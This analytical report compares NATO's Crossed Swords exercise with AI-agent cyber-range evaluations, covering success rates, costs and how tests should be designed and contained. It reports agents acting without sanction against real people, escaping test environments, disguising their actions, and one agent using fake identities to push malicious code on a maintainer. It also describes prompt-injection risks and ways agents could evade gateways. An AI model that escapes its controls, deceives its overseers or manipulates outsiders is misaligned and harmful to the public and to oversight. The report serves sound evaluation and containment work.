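| Cooling Tower | Attack an industrial control system in 7 steps | No defenders or defensive tools | Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 attempts (May 2026) |
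| Zero Energy | Take over the research part of a hardened corporate network | Strong security settings and automated protection, but nobody responding | GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12 attempts (November 2026) |

The Last Ones has four subnets (separate sections of a network) and about 20 machines, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* That is about a tenth of the size of the whole 2019 Crossed Swords range. The institute estimates that a human expert would take roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. The agent starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to trick an employee or find another way in.

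In the April test, a model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Tokens are the pieces of text, often shorter than a word, that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps over ten attempts and reached the end in three of them. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps.

These figures imply that Mythos Preview's seven failed attempts averaged about 18 steps. If the risk of failure had been the same at every step, they would have averaged only about 12. Seven failures are too few to be sure, but the agents probably got stuck at a few hard steps rather than making random mistakes. Results could then jump once a model can pass those steps, and the simple multiplication would not predict that jump.

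In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in three. With so few attempts, the difference could be due to chance. But the newer Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower three times, which no model had done before.

Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview completed it less often than the 32-step attack, so the number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty. A step might be anything from a routine login to a day's work for an expert.

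AISI pointed out that the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in Cooling Tower's ordinary IT systems, so its failure didn't show whether it could attack industrial equipment. A Crossed Swords sub-team could likewise fail to get from the office network to the power grid, which would leave its ability to attack the grid untested. The three later completions of Cooling Tower show that a model could get through both the IT and industrial systems, at least in simulation and without opposition.

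### Budgets and stalled attempts

An agent may fail an attempt only because it ran out of tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI, 2026) studied the effect of token budgets across seven benchmarks, including The Last Ones. Larger budgets substantially improved results in several fields, and newer models gained the most. The paper recommends reporting performance over a range of budgets instead of a single score. In AISI's April test, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens.

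The agents in these tests learned whether they had completed the task, but not whether they had made partial progress. Unlike the red teams at Crossed Swords, they had no instructors asking them leading questions. An agent's score on The Last Ones therefore measures unaided ability better than a red team's record in the exercise does, even though the test's network is simpler.

It is still hard to tell why an agent stalled. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stopped advancing. AISI couldn't tell from its progress whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. Better software around the model might help it follow the plan but would do less to make up for missing skill.

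*Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (2026) tries to locate such failures by dividing two attack scenarios into nine and ten expert-defined subtasks. One scenario starts on an ordinary workstation where an administrator is logged in, and the other starts with administrator access to a machine that leads further into the network. Both also require the agent to clean up after itself, a step missing from tests that end when the network is captured. The models tested include Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, both from November 2025, so their failures are poor evidence of what current models can't do.

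### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to remain difficult for some time. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no deliberately planted route, and its security controls are stronger, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). An agent can succeed at The Last Ones by finding what the designers put there, but Zero Energy's designers didn't know in advance how anyone would get through.

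The range imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The corporate, management and research parts of the company have separate account systems. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, and software on the machines looks for signs of attack.

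The agent starts with a connection to the network but no account on the company's systems. It has to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the research part and prove it by recovering a protected credential belonging to the main administrator there. AISI gave the models this objective and no further guidance.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 that finished, and an unrelated technical fault stopped a twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

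The model succeeded in all twelve attempts, but its true success rate could be below 100%. A model with a 78% success rate would succeed twelve times in a row about 5% of the time. Even 78% would be remarkable against a network with no planted route. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes AISI's caution that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

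The Astra models also behaved in ways AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses about the company's systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. This may matter more than the perfect score, because a model that can only apply known techniques would be of limited use against a target that has fixed the known weaknesses.

A router error complicates the result because it let the models reach protected internal services that they should have reached only after breaking into outside machines. They still had no login details, but AISI considers their starting position effectively that of an intruder who already had a foothold. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower also start after first access, so none of the three ranges has yet tested a complete intrusion from the outside. The institute plans to test outside and inside starts separately in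 the next version of Zero Energy.

Some other features of the range made the attack easier. Zorz reports that AISI switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it worked badly on the range's virtual machines, and that the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The effect of the network's small size is less clear. It has no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems, so an attacker has fewer ways in but also less to search.

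AISI also tested the models without the safeguards that normally block dangerous requests, so the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra would be less useful to a criminal than these results suggest. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to be more cautious with users flagged as potentially high risk, according to the model's system card, which describes its risks and tests. But a criminal could use a different model, and downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by only four to seven months in AISI's July tests.

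OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's safety framework. According to Thesis9, AISI considers its own results consistent with that rating because the models could devise and carry out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. The head start weakens the claim that the attack was end-to-end, but the models still had to work out how to get through the hardened internal systems.

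Both Astra models now succeed every time on Zero Energy, so it can distinguish them only by speed and cost. AISI had not yet tested other laboratories' models on it, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI is ahead. Because the range imitates an ordinary IT network, it also adds no direct evidence about industrial attacks. But Cooling Tower's IT systems stopped the first version of Mythos Preview, and it would be rash to assume they would stop an Astra model.

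### Results from other testers

In June 2026, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* by the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

Only three of those benchmarks measure whole intrusions: AISI's ranges, OpenAI's 15 internal ranges, and CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular. Most of the others test whether a model can exploit a weakness in a single program or website, so the seven-month lead is mainly in developing exploits. Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding unknown weaknesses. Companies reported many more serious flaws after its release, but they had also started spending far more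 on looking for them.

CyScenarioBench gives the clearest comparison between laboratories, because Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI that the laboratories' figures were comparable. Its score is the share of attempts in which a model completes the whole scenario. The newest figures come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026.

| Model | Scenarios completed | Source |
|---|---|---|
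| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 0% | Epoch AI |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 0% | Epoch AI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 16.6% | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 27% | Irregular |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 29.2% | Epoch AI |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 36.7% | Epoch AI |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 59% | Irregular |

Google and Meta have since replaced their models that scored zero, so those scores shouldn't count against either company today. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of these attempts and in every finished attempt at Zero Energy. The two tests use different networks and tasks, so the results don't conflict, but the lower score is a reason not to conclude from Zero Energy alone that the model can complete every intrusion.

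Scores also depend on how testers count successes. OpenAI counts one of its internal ranges as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. A model that succeeds in only 10% of attempts would have an 81% chance of solving such a range. This measure is sensible if an attacker can try many times unnoticed. A Crossed Swords commander, who has one operation and a deadline, would care much more about the 10% success rate per attempt.

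In 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen tested AI models by having them attack a defended company network. Only Claude Mythos got from first access to full control, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. To measure the models alone, the firm had each one issue a single command at a time, without a menu of tools or supporting software. Real attackers have no reason to accept those limits, and Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models in isolation understates the risk. A later addendum revises its ranking of the models. The firm also urges the United States to accelerate AI offence and defence, so its more dramatic conclusions should be read with some caution.

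### Defenders and the cost of being noticed

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. For that reason, AISI said in April that it couldn't be sure whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. Zero Energy has automated protection on its machines, but no security team watches the alerts, and no person or AI system responds to an attack. An agent can therefore set off any number of alerts and continue, unless the automated protection stops it.

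Defenders would make repeated tries riskier. On an undefended range, the agent that succeeds at each step 90% of the time will eventually complete all 32 steps if it can retry as often as it wants. If each failed try had a one-in-five chance of alerting a defender who ends the operation, the same agent would complete the attack only about half the time. A careful agent that fails less often, or fails quietly, would do better than a fast one against defenders, but the two could get the same score on an undefended range.

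The median attempt lasts 15.4 hours, which gives a security team time to notice something and disconnect a machine. Crossed Swords doesn't have a fully staffed defence either, but its blue team can respond to the attackers.

Newer tests fill parts of this gap. Irregular has a set of 22 challenges that includes a group of short ones on evasion, and GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 at least once. But evading detection in a short challenge is easier than doing so through a whole intrusion, where an agent has to stay undetected over many steps.

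Booz Allen scored its intrusion test from traffic records, security logs and intrusion-detection sensors rather than from the models' own reports. Similar records could also show how visible each attack was. A network with sensors doesn't necessarily have active defenders, though, and the published descriptions don't make clear how actively anyone defended this one.

The two ranges of Balassone and colleagues did have an AI defender, but the attacker was Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. The Astra models' ability to beat an active defence will remain unknown until AISI publishes results from those ranges.

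### One agent, one goal and no lawyers

The AISI ranges place one agent on a network and give it one objective. The agent doesn't have to choose between targets, pass a password to a colleague or wait for soldiers to bring back a laptop, and no commander changes the plan partway through. The ranges therefore leave out much of what Crossed Swords trains, although a single agent may not need the same division of labour because it can handle websites, networks and forensics itself.

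Zero Energy's goal, recovering an administrator's credential, is also narrow. Reaching it shows that the agent could control the research systems, but not that it could cause a particular effect at a particular time, as the fictional mission against the naval base requires.

AISI regards its results as a lower bound on what the agents can do. Zorz reports that the institute expects better supporting software, bigger budgets or a person steering the agent to improve the results, and that it didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

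AISI commissioned a separate randomised trial to measure uplift, meaning how much better people perform with AI than without it. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 157 participants attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. The trial focused on attackers below expert level, so it can't show how much an experienced red team would gain. It also ended before the release of any of the models discussed above that completed a whole AISI range.

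The published range designs also lack legal limits. The agents get no rules of engagement, and the accounts of Zero Energy mention no neutral company's server that the agents must leave alone. A range's isolation can fail, so agents may need such rules even where there seems to be nobody to harm.

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine cyber test. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute had given them access to the open internet, as a real attacker would have, and had disabled some of their safety filters. An attacker in Crossed Swords who moved from the target network into someone else's would have broken the mission's legal limits.

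AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume, with tighter internet controls, real-time monitoring and a review of how it designs tests. AISI kept internet access off throughout the Zero Energy test. This protects outsiders, but it also removes a resource that real attackers use, and the test can't show whether the agents would have stayed within their task with internet access.

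## Can running AI agents inside the exercise show what they can do?

Headquarters staff at Crossed Swords first used language models in 2025, to help them plan, and in 2026 participants built their own AI agents. Nobody appears to have published measured results from either trial. The exercise could show how much AI helps a trained team, but only if the organisers compared such teams with teams working without it. It is much less suited to showing what an agent can do alone.

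### Planning with a small server in 2025

Dall and Hladky describe the 2025 trial as initial experimentation. The organisers set up their own server with limited computing power and ran openly available models on it. They used two free programs: Ollama, which runs language models on a local computer, and Open WebUI, which lets people question a model through a web browser. The staff planned first without AI and then with it.

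The organisers supplied the exercise's story, background books on the fictional countries and a description of the starting situation. They added NATO's doctrine for cyberspace operations and the first four phases of its planning directive, which take a headquarters from the first signs of a crisis to a finished plan. They also included standard templates for describing aspects of a country, such as its politics, economy and infrastructure.

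The slides show retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the documents for passages related to a question and gives them to the model with the question. The answer therefore depends on the search as well as the model. In the invented mission against the naval base, a planner might ask which sites supply the Crimsonian fleet. If the country book describes the fuel depot in its chapter on energy and the search returns only passages about the navy, the model may leave out the depot. A planner who used the model to avoid reading the book will not notice the omission.

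Dall and Hladky give similar cautions. Users have to know the field, the documents and the procedures to ask a useful question, and they need expertise to check the answer and find what is missing. But the model produces in seconds what would have taken several hours to compile. The directors want a person to stay involved in decisions.

The comparison of seconds with hours covers only drafting time, and staff still have to check the draft. If a summary takes four hours to write by hand and three hours to check when a model writes it, using the model saves one hour. Checking may also be hardest for the people who need the most help. In the 2021 headquarters, many staff didn't understand the environment they were operating in.

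The slides contain no planning times or quality scores for either round. Even if the organisers had timed both rounds, the order would have made the result hard to interpret, because the staff had already practised once when they started using AI. Two groups working in opposite orders would solve this problem. In an invented example, each group plans the same two operations:

| Group | First operation | Second operation | Time saved on the second |
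|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 hours, without AI | 3 hours, with AI | 3 hours |
| B | 5 hours, with AI | 4 hours, without AI | 1 hour |

Group A planned its second operation, with AI, in half the time of its first. But group B also got faster, even though it gave up AI for the second operation. If the groups are equally good and benefit equally from practice, practice saved two hours and AI saved one. The estimate for AI holds even if the second operation was simply easier, since it was easier for both groups.

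A trial like this would still provide little evidence about the best models. The 2025 server could run only the models its hardware could support, and openly available models have improved a great deal since then. The local server's clear advantage was that no exercise data had to leave the building.

### Agents in 2026

In November 2026, participants built, deployed and evaluated AI agents for cyber operations, according to Fox and Lion. They used Daybreak, an OpenAI programme that gives vetted defenders access to the company's cybersecurity models. *Учения у границ России* (Suciu, 2026), a Russian translation of an article from The National Interest, reports that Daybreak was part of the exercise for the first time and that participants used it with a local environment and under human control. Tucker (2026) reported in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* that OpenAI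 helped the operators.

It is unclear what the agents did. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* (2026) says Daybreak is for authorised work such as reviewing software, investigating suspicious activity, confirming vulnerabilities and testing fixes. Most of these are defenders' tasks. Kovacs (2026), in *NATO’s Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*, describes the agents as part of offensive training. Both descriptions could be right, since the participants included attackers, threat hunters and forensic specialists. But the term "agents for cyber operations" covers both an agent that sorts logs for the forensics sub-team and one that breaks into a power company, and success at the first task is very little evidence of ability at the second.

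"Human control" is similarly vague. *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning* (Sarjakivi and Moilanen, 2026) mentions a five-level scale that other researchers developed for safety-critical decisions. At the lowest level, the machine only advises. As the level rises, people move into a checking and backup role, and at the highest they leave the decision loop. An operator who approves every command and one who reads a log in the evening both exercise some control, but their agents' results would mean very different things.

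Neither the CCDCOE nor OpenAI appears to have published performance figures for the exercise by early December. Public accounts don't give the number of agents, the tasks they attempted, their success rate or how often people had to step in. While the exercise was under way, Teige wrote that it was testing how AI changes cyber operations and which human decisions are needed to keep them under control. That is a reasonable aim, but meeting it requires the information missing from the public accounts.

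The figures published alongside the news concern other work. NATO used up to 300 billion tokens a month, but this measures use rather than results. EconoTimes' *OpenAI says NATO uses AI tools to help defend allied networks* (2026) points out that OpenAI gave no period for the figure. *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the European Union's cyber agency and its emergency response team used several companies' models to review 27 software projects. The software's maintainers assessed 88 potential flaws and confirmed that 95% of them were real.

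This is good evidence that models can find real flaws, because outsiders checked the findings. It doesn't show how many flaws the models missed. According to a report that Fox and Lion cite, the review also covered source code rather than running applications. An intruder, by contrast, often has no source code and has to find a way through a working network.

### AI plans and 17 human teams

There are more detailed numbers on planning, but they come from Locked Shields and concern defence. Sarjakivi and Moilanen compared AI-written plans with what human teams did at Locked Shields 2025. All 17 defending teams had received the same scenario, rules of engagement and operations order, so the researchers could give an AI agent the same task and compare its choices with those of many experts. Sarjakivi knew the task well from leading the Finnish team that won in 2022, according to the pair's own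 biographical note.

The researchers built five versions of the agent. The first had only a short instruction, and the second had a carefully written one. The third could also search a store of documents. For the fourth, they selected the most relevant information by hand and put it into the instructions. The fifth added a wargaming tool that looked for weaknesses in the fourth agent's plan and suggested improvements.

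The researchers ran each version on GPT-5, which OpenAI hosts, and on gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1-0528, which a military could run on its own hardware. They ran each of the 15 combinations three times and kept the best response from each. Three people who had led national teams at Locked Shields and written those teams' plans scored the 15 responses.

| Aspect of the plan | AI agents | Human teams |
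|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 7 out of 10 for the fourth version, the best | Not scored |
| Whether a team could carry it out | 80% for the fourth version | Not scored |
| Choice of what to defend first | 100% for the fourth version with GPT-5 | Not scored |
| Team size | On average 85% below the human average | High-performing teams were 23% below the average |
| Chain of command | More than 93% had few levels | More than 81% had a layer between the commander and squad leaders |
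| Teams organised around what they defend, or in a matrix | 33% | The most common approach |

The agents were good at setting priorities but poor at deciding how many people they needed. Human teams averaged 200 people, but the agents would have proposed about 30. Teams have grown more than tenfold in ten years, and Sarjakivi and Moilanen suggest that the models had learned from older accounts. The better teams were smaller than average, though, so the agents may have been right that more people don't guarantee success.

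The fifth version did worse than the fourth, even though it had an extra tool for improving the plan. It concentrated on technical details, some of them invented, and lost the complete list of what the team had to defend. Giving an agent more information and more steps can therefore make its plan worse. Only the fourth version with GPT-5 produced a list with no invented or missing items.

Sarjakivi and Moilanen conclude that AI can significantly accelerate planning. This is plausible, but they report no planning times for either the agents or the human teams. The human plans were also unavailable, so the experts couldn't score them, and the researchers had to infer the human decisions from reports the teams wrote after the exercise. Without human scores, a score of 7 out of 10, for example, doesn't show whether an agent's plan was better or worse than the average human plan.

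Keeping the best of three responses made the agents look more reliable than they were. If an agent writes a good plan half the time, at least one of three attempts will be good 87.5% of the time. The study found large differences between runs, so this selection may have mattered a lot. A headquarters could also keep the best of three plans, but only if somebody there can recognise it.

All three models date from 2025, and current models would probably do better. The study shows that an agent could already write a useful first draft of a defensive plan more than a year ago. Nobody carried out the plans, so the study doesn't show whether a team following one would have defended its network well. It also provides no direct evidence about planning an attack, where staff have to choose targets and stay within legal limits.

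The method would be hard to repeat at Crossed Swords. At Locked Shields, 17 teams solved the same problem, so comparing their plans shows how much good human plans differ. Crossed Swords had two headquarters in 2025, and if they had different roles, there may be only one human plan for each problem.

### One mission a year

Crossed Swords also produces very little data on whole missions. By 2019, the red team had completed every objective in only one of about five editions. If every mission had the same chance of full completion, a 95% confidence interval for that chance would run from roughly 0.5% to 72%.

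This calculation is generous because the missions didn't all have the same chance of success. The participants, targets and commanders changed from one edition to the next, so the record doesn't describe any particular team.

We would learn almost nothing from adding AI to the next edition and comparing the result. Even if AI raised the chance of full completion from 20% to 50%, a very large improvement, the organisers would need about 39 missions with AI and 39 without, or 78 years at one mission a year, to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual level of statistical significance.

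The organisers could instead run agents repeatedly on a saved copy of the range, with staff restoring the virtual machines between attempts. With 100 runs, they could estimate a success rate to within about ten percentage points. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt on the AI Security Institute's hardest range cost $168. At that rate, 100 runs would cost about $17,000 in model use, though runs on a larger network might cost more.

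These runs would leave out some of what makes Crossed Swords distinctive. Blue-team members can't spend weeks judging whether a fictional employee would open each malicious message, so the organisers would have to replace them with fixed rules or another model. Soldiers also can't repeat the raid to fetch the laptop 100 times, so a saved copy could include the laptop's contents and release them when the agent asks for the raid, but then the agent would not have to coordinate with anybody.

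Scenarios also change between exercises, so 100 runs on the 2026 network would give a good estimate of an agent's performance on that network but a poor one for the next. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did much worse on Irregular's scenarios than on Zero Energy. If the organisers keep copies of earlier ranges, running an agent ten times on each of ten ranges would measure its general ability better than running it 100 times on one.

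The weakness of old ranges is that a model may have read about them in training, since hundreds of participants have seen them and may have published descriptions. The organisers could reduce this problem by running the agents just before or during the exercise, while the scenario is still new.

The human sample would be small in any case, because each team can attempt a scenario only once without already knowing it. An agent can start each run with no memory of the last one, but people remember how they broke into a network. Even with 100 agent runs, the organisers might have only one or two human attempts for comparison.

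### When people and agents share the work

Participants in 2026 built the agents and supervised them, so any results would be for people and AI together. They could show uplift if the organisers had also measured similar people without AI. They couldn't show autonomous ability. The two can differ greatly, as in these invented results from a set of ten tasks:

| Team and agent | People alone | Agent alone | People with the agent | Uplift |
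|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert team, strong agent | 8 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Novice team, weak agent | 3 | 0 | 7 | 4 |

The strong agent gives the smaller uplift because the experts could already do most of what it does. The weak agent completes nothing alone, but it explains error messages and writes short programs, which is the help the novices need. Someone who knew only the uplift would conclude that the weak agent was more dangerous. That might be right for a government worried about unskilled attackers, but it would be wrong for one worried about an agent acting without people.

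An exercise with only mixed teams measures only how people perform with the agent. To measure how each performs alone, the organisers also need a matched team without AI and separate runs of the agent without people.

Human control can also improve or worsen an agent's results. An operator who rejects the one command that would have alerted the blue team makes the agent look stealthier than it is. But if an agent issues 600 commands and a person needs 30 seconds to approve each, the approvals alone take five hours. An agent that misses its deadline for this reason might have met it unsupervised.

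An agent's performance also depends on who builds it. A participant with only a few days may give the agent poor instructions or leave out a tool it needs, while another may do much better with the same model. A failure in the exercise is therefore weak evidence that the model can't do the task. A success is more informative, but only if the record shows which steps the agent took by itself.

Comparing matched teams is difficult. If the organisers split a red team of fifty in half, each half's five sub-teams would have about five people each, fewer than the six to ten that the organisers found to work best. They would also need two separate ranges, because on a shared range a password that the AI-assisted group found could help the other group, which would make the measured uplift too small.

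With only two teams, one unusually talented hacker could also decide the outcome. The organisers could reduce this problem by having the teams swap, so that each attacks one target with AI and another without it, as the two planning groups did in the earlier example. They would also have to pair participants with similar experience, then split each pair between the teams at random.

Locked Shields would be a better place for such a trial, since its teams already defend separate copies of the same network. The organisers could give AI to eight teams and not to eight others, but they could detect only large effects. If six of the eight teams with AI prevented a fuel spill and three of the eight without it did, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large almost a third of the time. Teams that had trained for months to win might also object to losing access to AI.

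### Hints from the staff

The liaisons' hints would complicate any comparison between teams, and they can be even harder to notice when teams use agents. In the naval-base mission, a liaison might ask an operator about the depot's contractors, and the operator might then instruct the agent to look for them. Unless the organisers record every instruction as well as every hint, a later reader may credit the agent with the idea.

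A useful log would record when a liaison gave each hint, the exact words, and what the sub-team and its agent did next. The organisers could then report how far each team got before its first hint and how far it got by the end. Only counting hints would be misleading, because one question about contractors may help a team more than five reminders to check the time.

The liaisons also know which teams have AI. A liaison who expects the agent to solve the problem may wait longer before helping, and one who wants it to succeed may help sooner. The organisers could reduce this bias by writing the hints in advance and giving them at fixed points, for example after 90 minutes without progress.

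A log still can't show what would have happened without the hint. The organisers can find out for agents by rerunning the scenario without help. Doing the same with people would mean leaving some participants stuck, which would make the exercise worse because they have come to Tallinn to learn.

### Who publishes the results

Governments have good reasons to restrict the results. Publishing how an agent defeated a certain controller could help attackers, and publishing why it failed could reveal what an ally cannot do. Companies that lend equipment may not want its weaknesses published. But Dall and Hladky label the 2025 exercise and its documentation unclassified, so secrecy rules probably don't explain the lack of numbers from that year's planning trial. The trial may have been too small to measure anything.

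Publishing only the successes would be worse than publishing nothing. If the organisers tried ten agents and described only the one that worked, readers would get a much too favourable picture, even if the description were accurate. The organisers could avoid this by announcing in advance how many agents they will test and on what, then publishing the number of attempts, successes, hints and human interventions. Attackers could not learn how to break into anything from these figures.

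OpenAI also has an interest in the outcome. It supplied the models, helped participants build the agents and published an account of the work. A good result at Crossed Swords could help it win business from NATO, a valuable customer that still seems to be choosing between suppliers. Zorz reports that Dylan Browne, who heads NATO's communications agency, said experience with the models would help the agency "evaluate competing solutions and make informed procurement decisions".

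Nothing public suggests that OpenAI influenced any evaluation. Its help could make the test more informative, because a supplier knows how to get the best performance from its own models. But the comparison would be unfair if OpenAI's engineers tuned its agent while participants set up a rival's by themselves. The organisers could let each supplier prepare its agent before the exercise, then keep all suppliers out of the room while independent staff run and score the tests.

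### Agents on a range with real hardware

Croxton reported in *July’s breakout at OpenAI was far more complex than initially realized* (2026) that AI agents had reached systems outside their test environments that year, and that hundreds of them at OpenAI had cooperated to escape and had disguised their actions. A range like the one at Crossed Swords has more ways out than a purely virtual one, and an agent could permanently damage the range's equipment.

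Some of the targets communicate by radio, and a network firewall cannot contain signals from an unmanned aircraft, a military radio or a mobile base station. The base stations in the published design were also connected to the Latvian operator's live network. The organisers could partly rely on human trainees to understand which phones were part of the exercise. If they run agents, they should remove the live connection and use a separate test network inside a shielded room.

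The devices also need limits that an agent cannot change. If the task is to take full control of an unmanned vehicle, a stop button that works through the vehicle's own software is useless once the agent succeeds. The organisers need a separate cut-off, with its own power and radio link, and a physical barrier around the vehicle. The power-grid target should supply lamps or other test equipment, never the building where people are working.

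Controllers and terminal units can keep changes after an attack. If an agent alters a device's built-in software in one run, the next run may start with the device already compromised, which would make the success rate too high. Staff might also return the altered device to the company that lent it. They therefore have to reinstall and check the software between runs and again before returning the equipment, which makes 100 runs on real hardware much slower than 100 on virtual machines.

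If the model runs on a supplier's servers, every agent needs a connection to the internet, which creates another way out of the range. Sarjakivi and Moilanen cite the programmer Simon Willison's rule that an agent should never have access to secret data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally all at once. An attacking agent can't avoid untrusted content, because it has to read files on the enemy's machines, where the blue team might plant instructions for it. The organisers must therefore keep real secrets off the range or cut the agent's outside communication.

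A local model, like those on the 2025 server, would allow complete isolation, but the best models aren't available for download. For a hosted model, the organisers could allow traffic to only one address and record it at a gateway they control. This wouldn't be perfectly safe, since an agent could try to hide data in its messages to the model or look for a flaw in the gateway.

Because agents may disguise their actions, the staff can't rely on the agents' own logs. The yellow team already collects network traffic independently of the attackers, and it could use similar sensors at the edge of the range to detect any attempt to leave and raise an alarm. Somebody also needs the authority to disconnect everything at once, without asking the exercise director whether the mission can continue without the agent.

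Requiring a person to approve every command to a physical device would add protection, but the agent would no longer act autonomously once it reached the industrial system. The organisers could instead let agents work alone against simulated devices and supervise them on real ones. This would show whether an agent can attack the simulation by itself, and whether the same attack works on real equipment when a person approves each command.

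## What could tests of AI agents borrow from Crossed Swords?

Evaluators can't get the measurements they need from the yearly event itself, but they can copy parts of its design onto a range that they restore after every attempt. Independent monitoring and rules of engagement look like the most valuable parts to copy, because a plain count of completed steps doesn't show whether anyone noticed the agent or whether it attacked a neutral company. Researchers built small tests of both parts in 2026. Having a person control whether the agent gets its first foothold and using real industrial devices would also be useful, but would make each attempt much more expensive.

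### An effect instead of a list of steps

In the invented mission against the Crimsonian naval base, the commander wants the fuel pumps idle from hour 20 to hour 24. If a test counted completed steps, an agent that followed the whole plan but stopped the pumps from hour 10 to hour 14 would get full marks, even though the fleet would still sail with full tanks. An agent that found an unplanned way in, skipped half the steps and stopped the pumps at the right time would score badly. A test that judged the effect on the pumps would fail the first agent and pass the second.

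The designers have to provide a target for the effect, including staff or software that might restart the pumps, and build an automatic check of what happened and when. A mission with a 24-hour clock also makes every run last a day.

The main drawback of a pass-or-fail result is that testers learn very little about agents that fail. An agent that fails ten times out of ten could still have a true success rate of up to about 26%, and the result wouldn't show whether it got stuck at the first login or at the pumps. Testers should therefore keep milestones as a second measure. AISI already marks named milestones on its charts for The Last Ones. A milestone should describe a state, such as control of the depot's network, so that it counts however the agent got there.

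### Several routes and some decoys

If a range has only one route, testers can't tell whether an agent that gets stuck would have looked for another. For example, one network in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) had two similar entry servers in front of four databases. When an AI defender secured one server, the attacker, Claude Opus 4.6, went in through the other and still captured four of the six machines' hidden texts. A test with only the first server would have recorded a complete failure.

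A test could also close a route partway through, as the lawyers do in the invented mission when they refuse permission to enter the contractor's server. Testers could then measure how long the agent takes to change its plan.

Designers have to make every extra route work, and two routes are rarely equally hard, so agents that choose different routes are harder to compare. Planted routes also have a weakness that AISI avoided in Zero Energy, which is that an agent may only be good at finding what designers put there. Planted alternatives seem better for studying an agent's decisions, while a network without them seems better for studying whether it can discover an attack.

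Decoys would show how much time an agent wastes and whether it recognises a trap. *ATOBench* warns agents to treat everything the target displays as untrusted evidence, and not to stop just because a page claims the system is secure. The warning is sensible for real work, but it means the test partly measures how well agents follow it. Testers could run each case with and without the warning. They would also need some real systems that look suspicious, to identify agents that avoid anything unusual.

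### A gate on the first foothold

AISI's ranges start after the intruder has gained access, but at Crossed Swords a role-player decides whether a fictional employee falls for a malicious message. Adding this step to an AI test would show whether an agent can get in and how many attempts it needs.

Agents may well try to persuade people. According to AISI, one agent in the July incident invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. Testers could use role-players on an isolated range to measure how convincing such attempts are without involving strangers.

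Human judgement takes a lot of time, though. If an agent sends five messages per run and an expert needs six minutes for each, 100 runs take 50 hours of the expert's time. A language model could play the employee very cheaply, but then a success shows only that the agent can fool that model. Testers could have both experts and the model judge the same 200 messages, then publish how often the two disagree.

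The gate can also keep testers from seeing what an agent can do on the network, because an agent that writes poor messages never gets there. Testers should therefore also run the same mission with the agent given a foothold at the start. AISI plans a similar approach, with separate outside and inside starts.

### Monitoring that records when somebody notices

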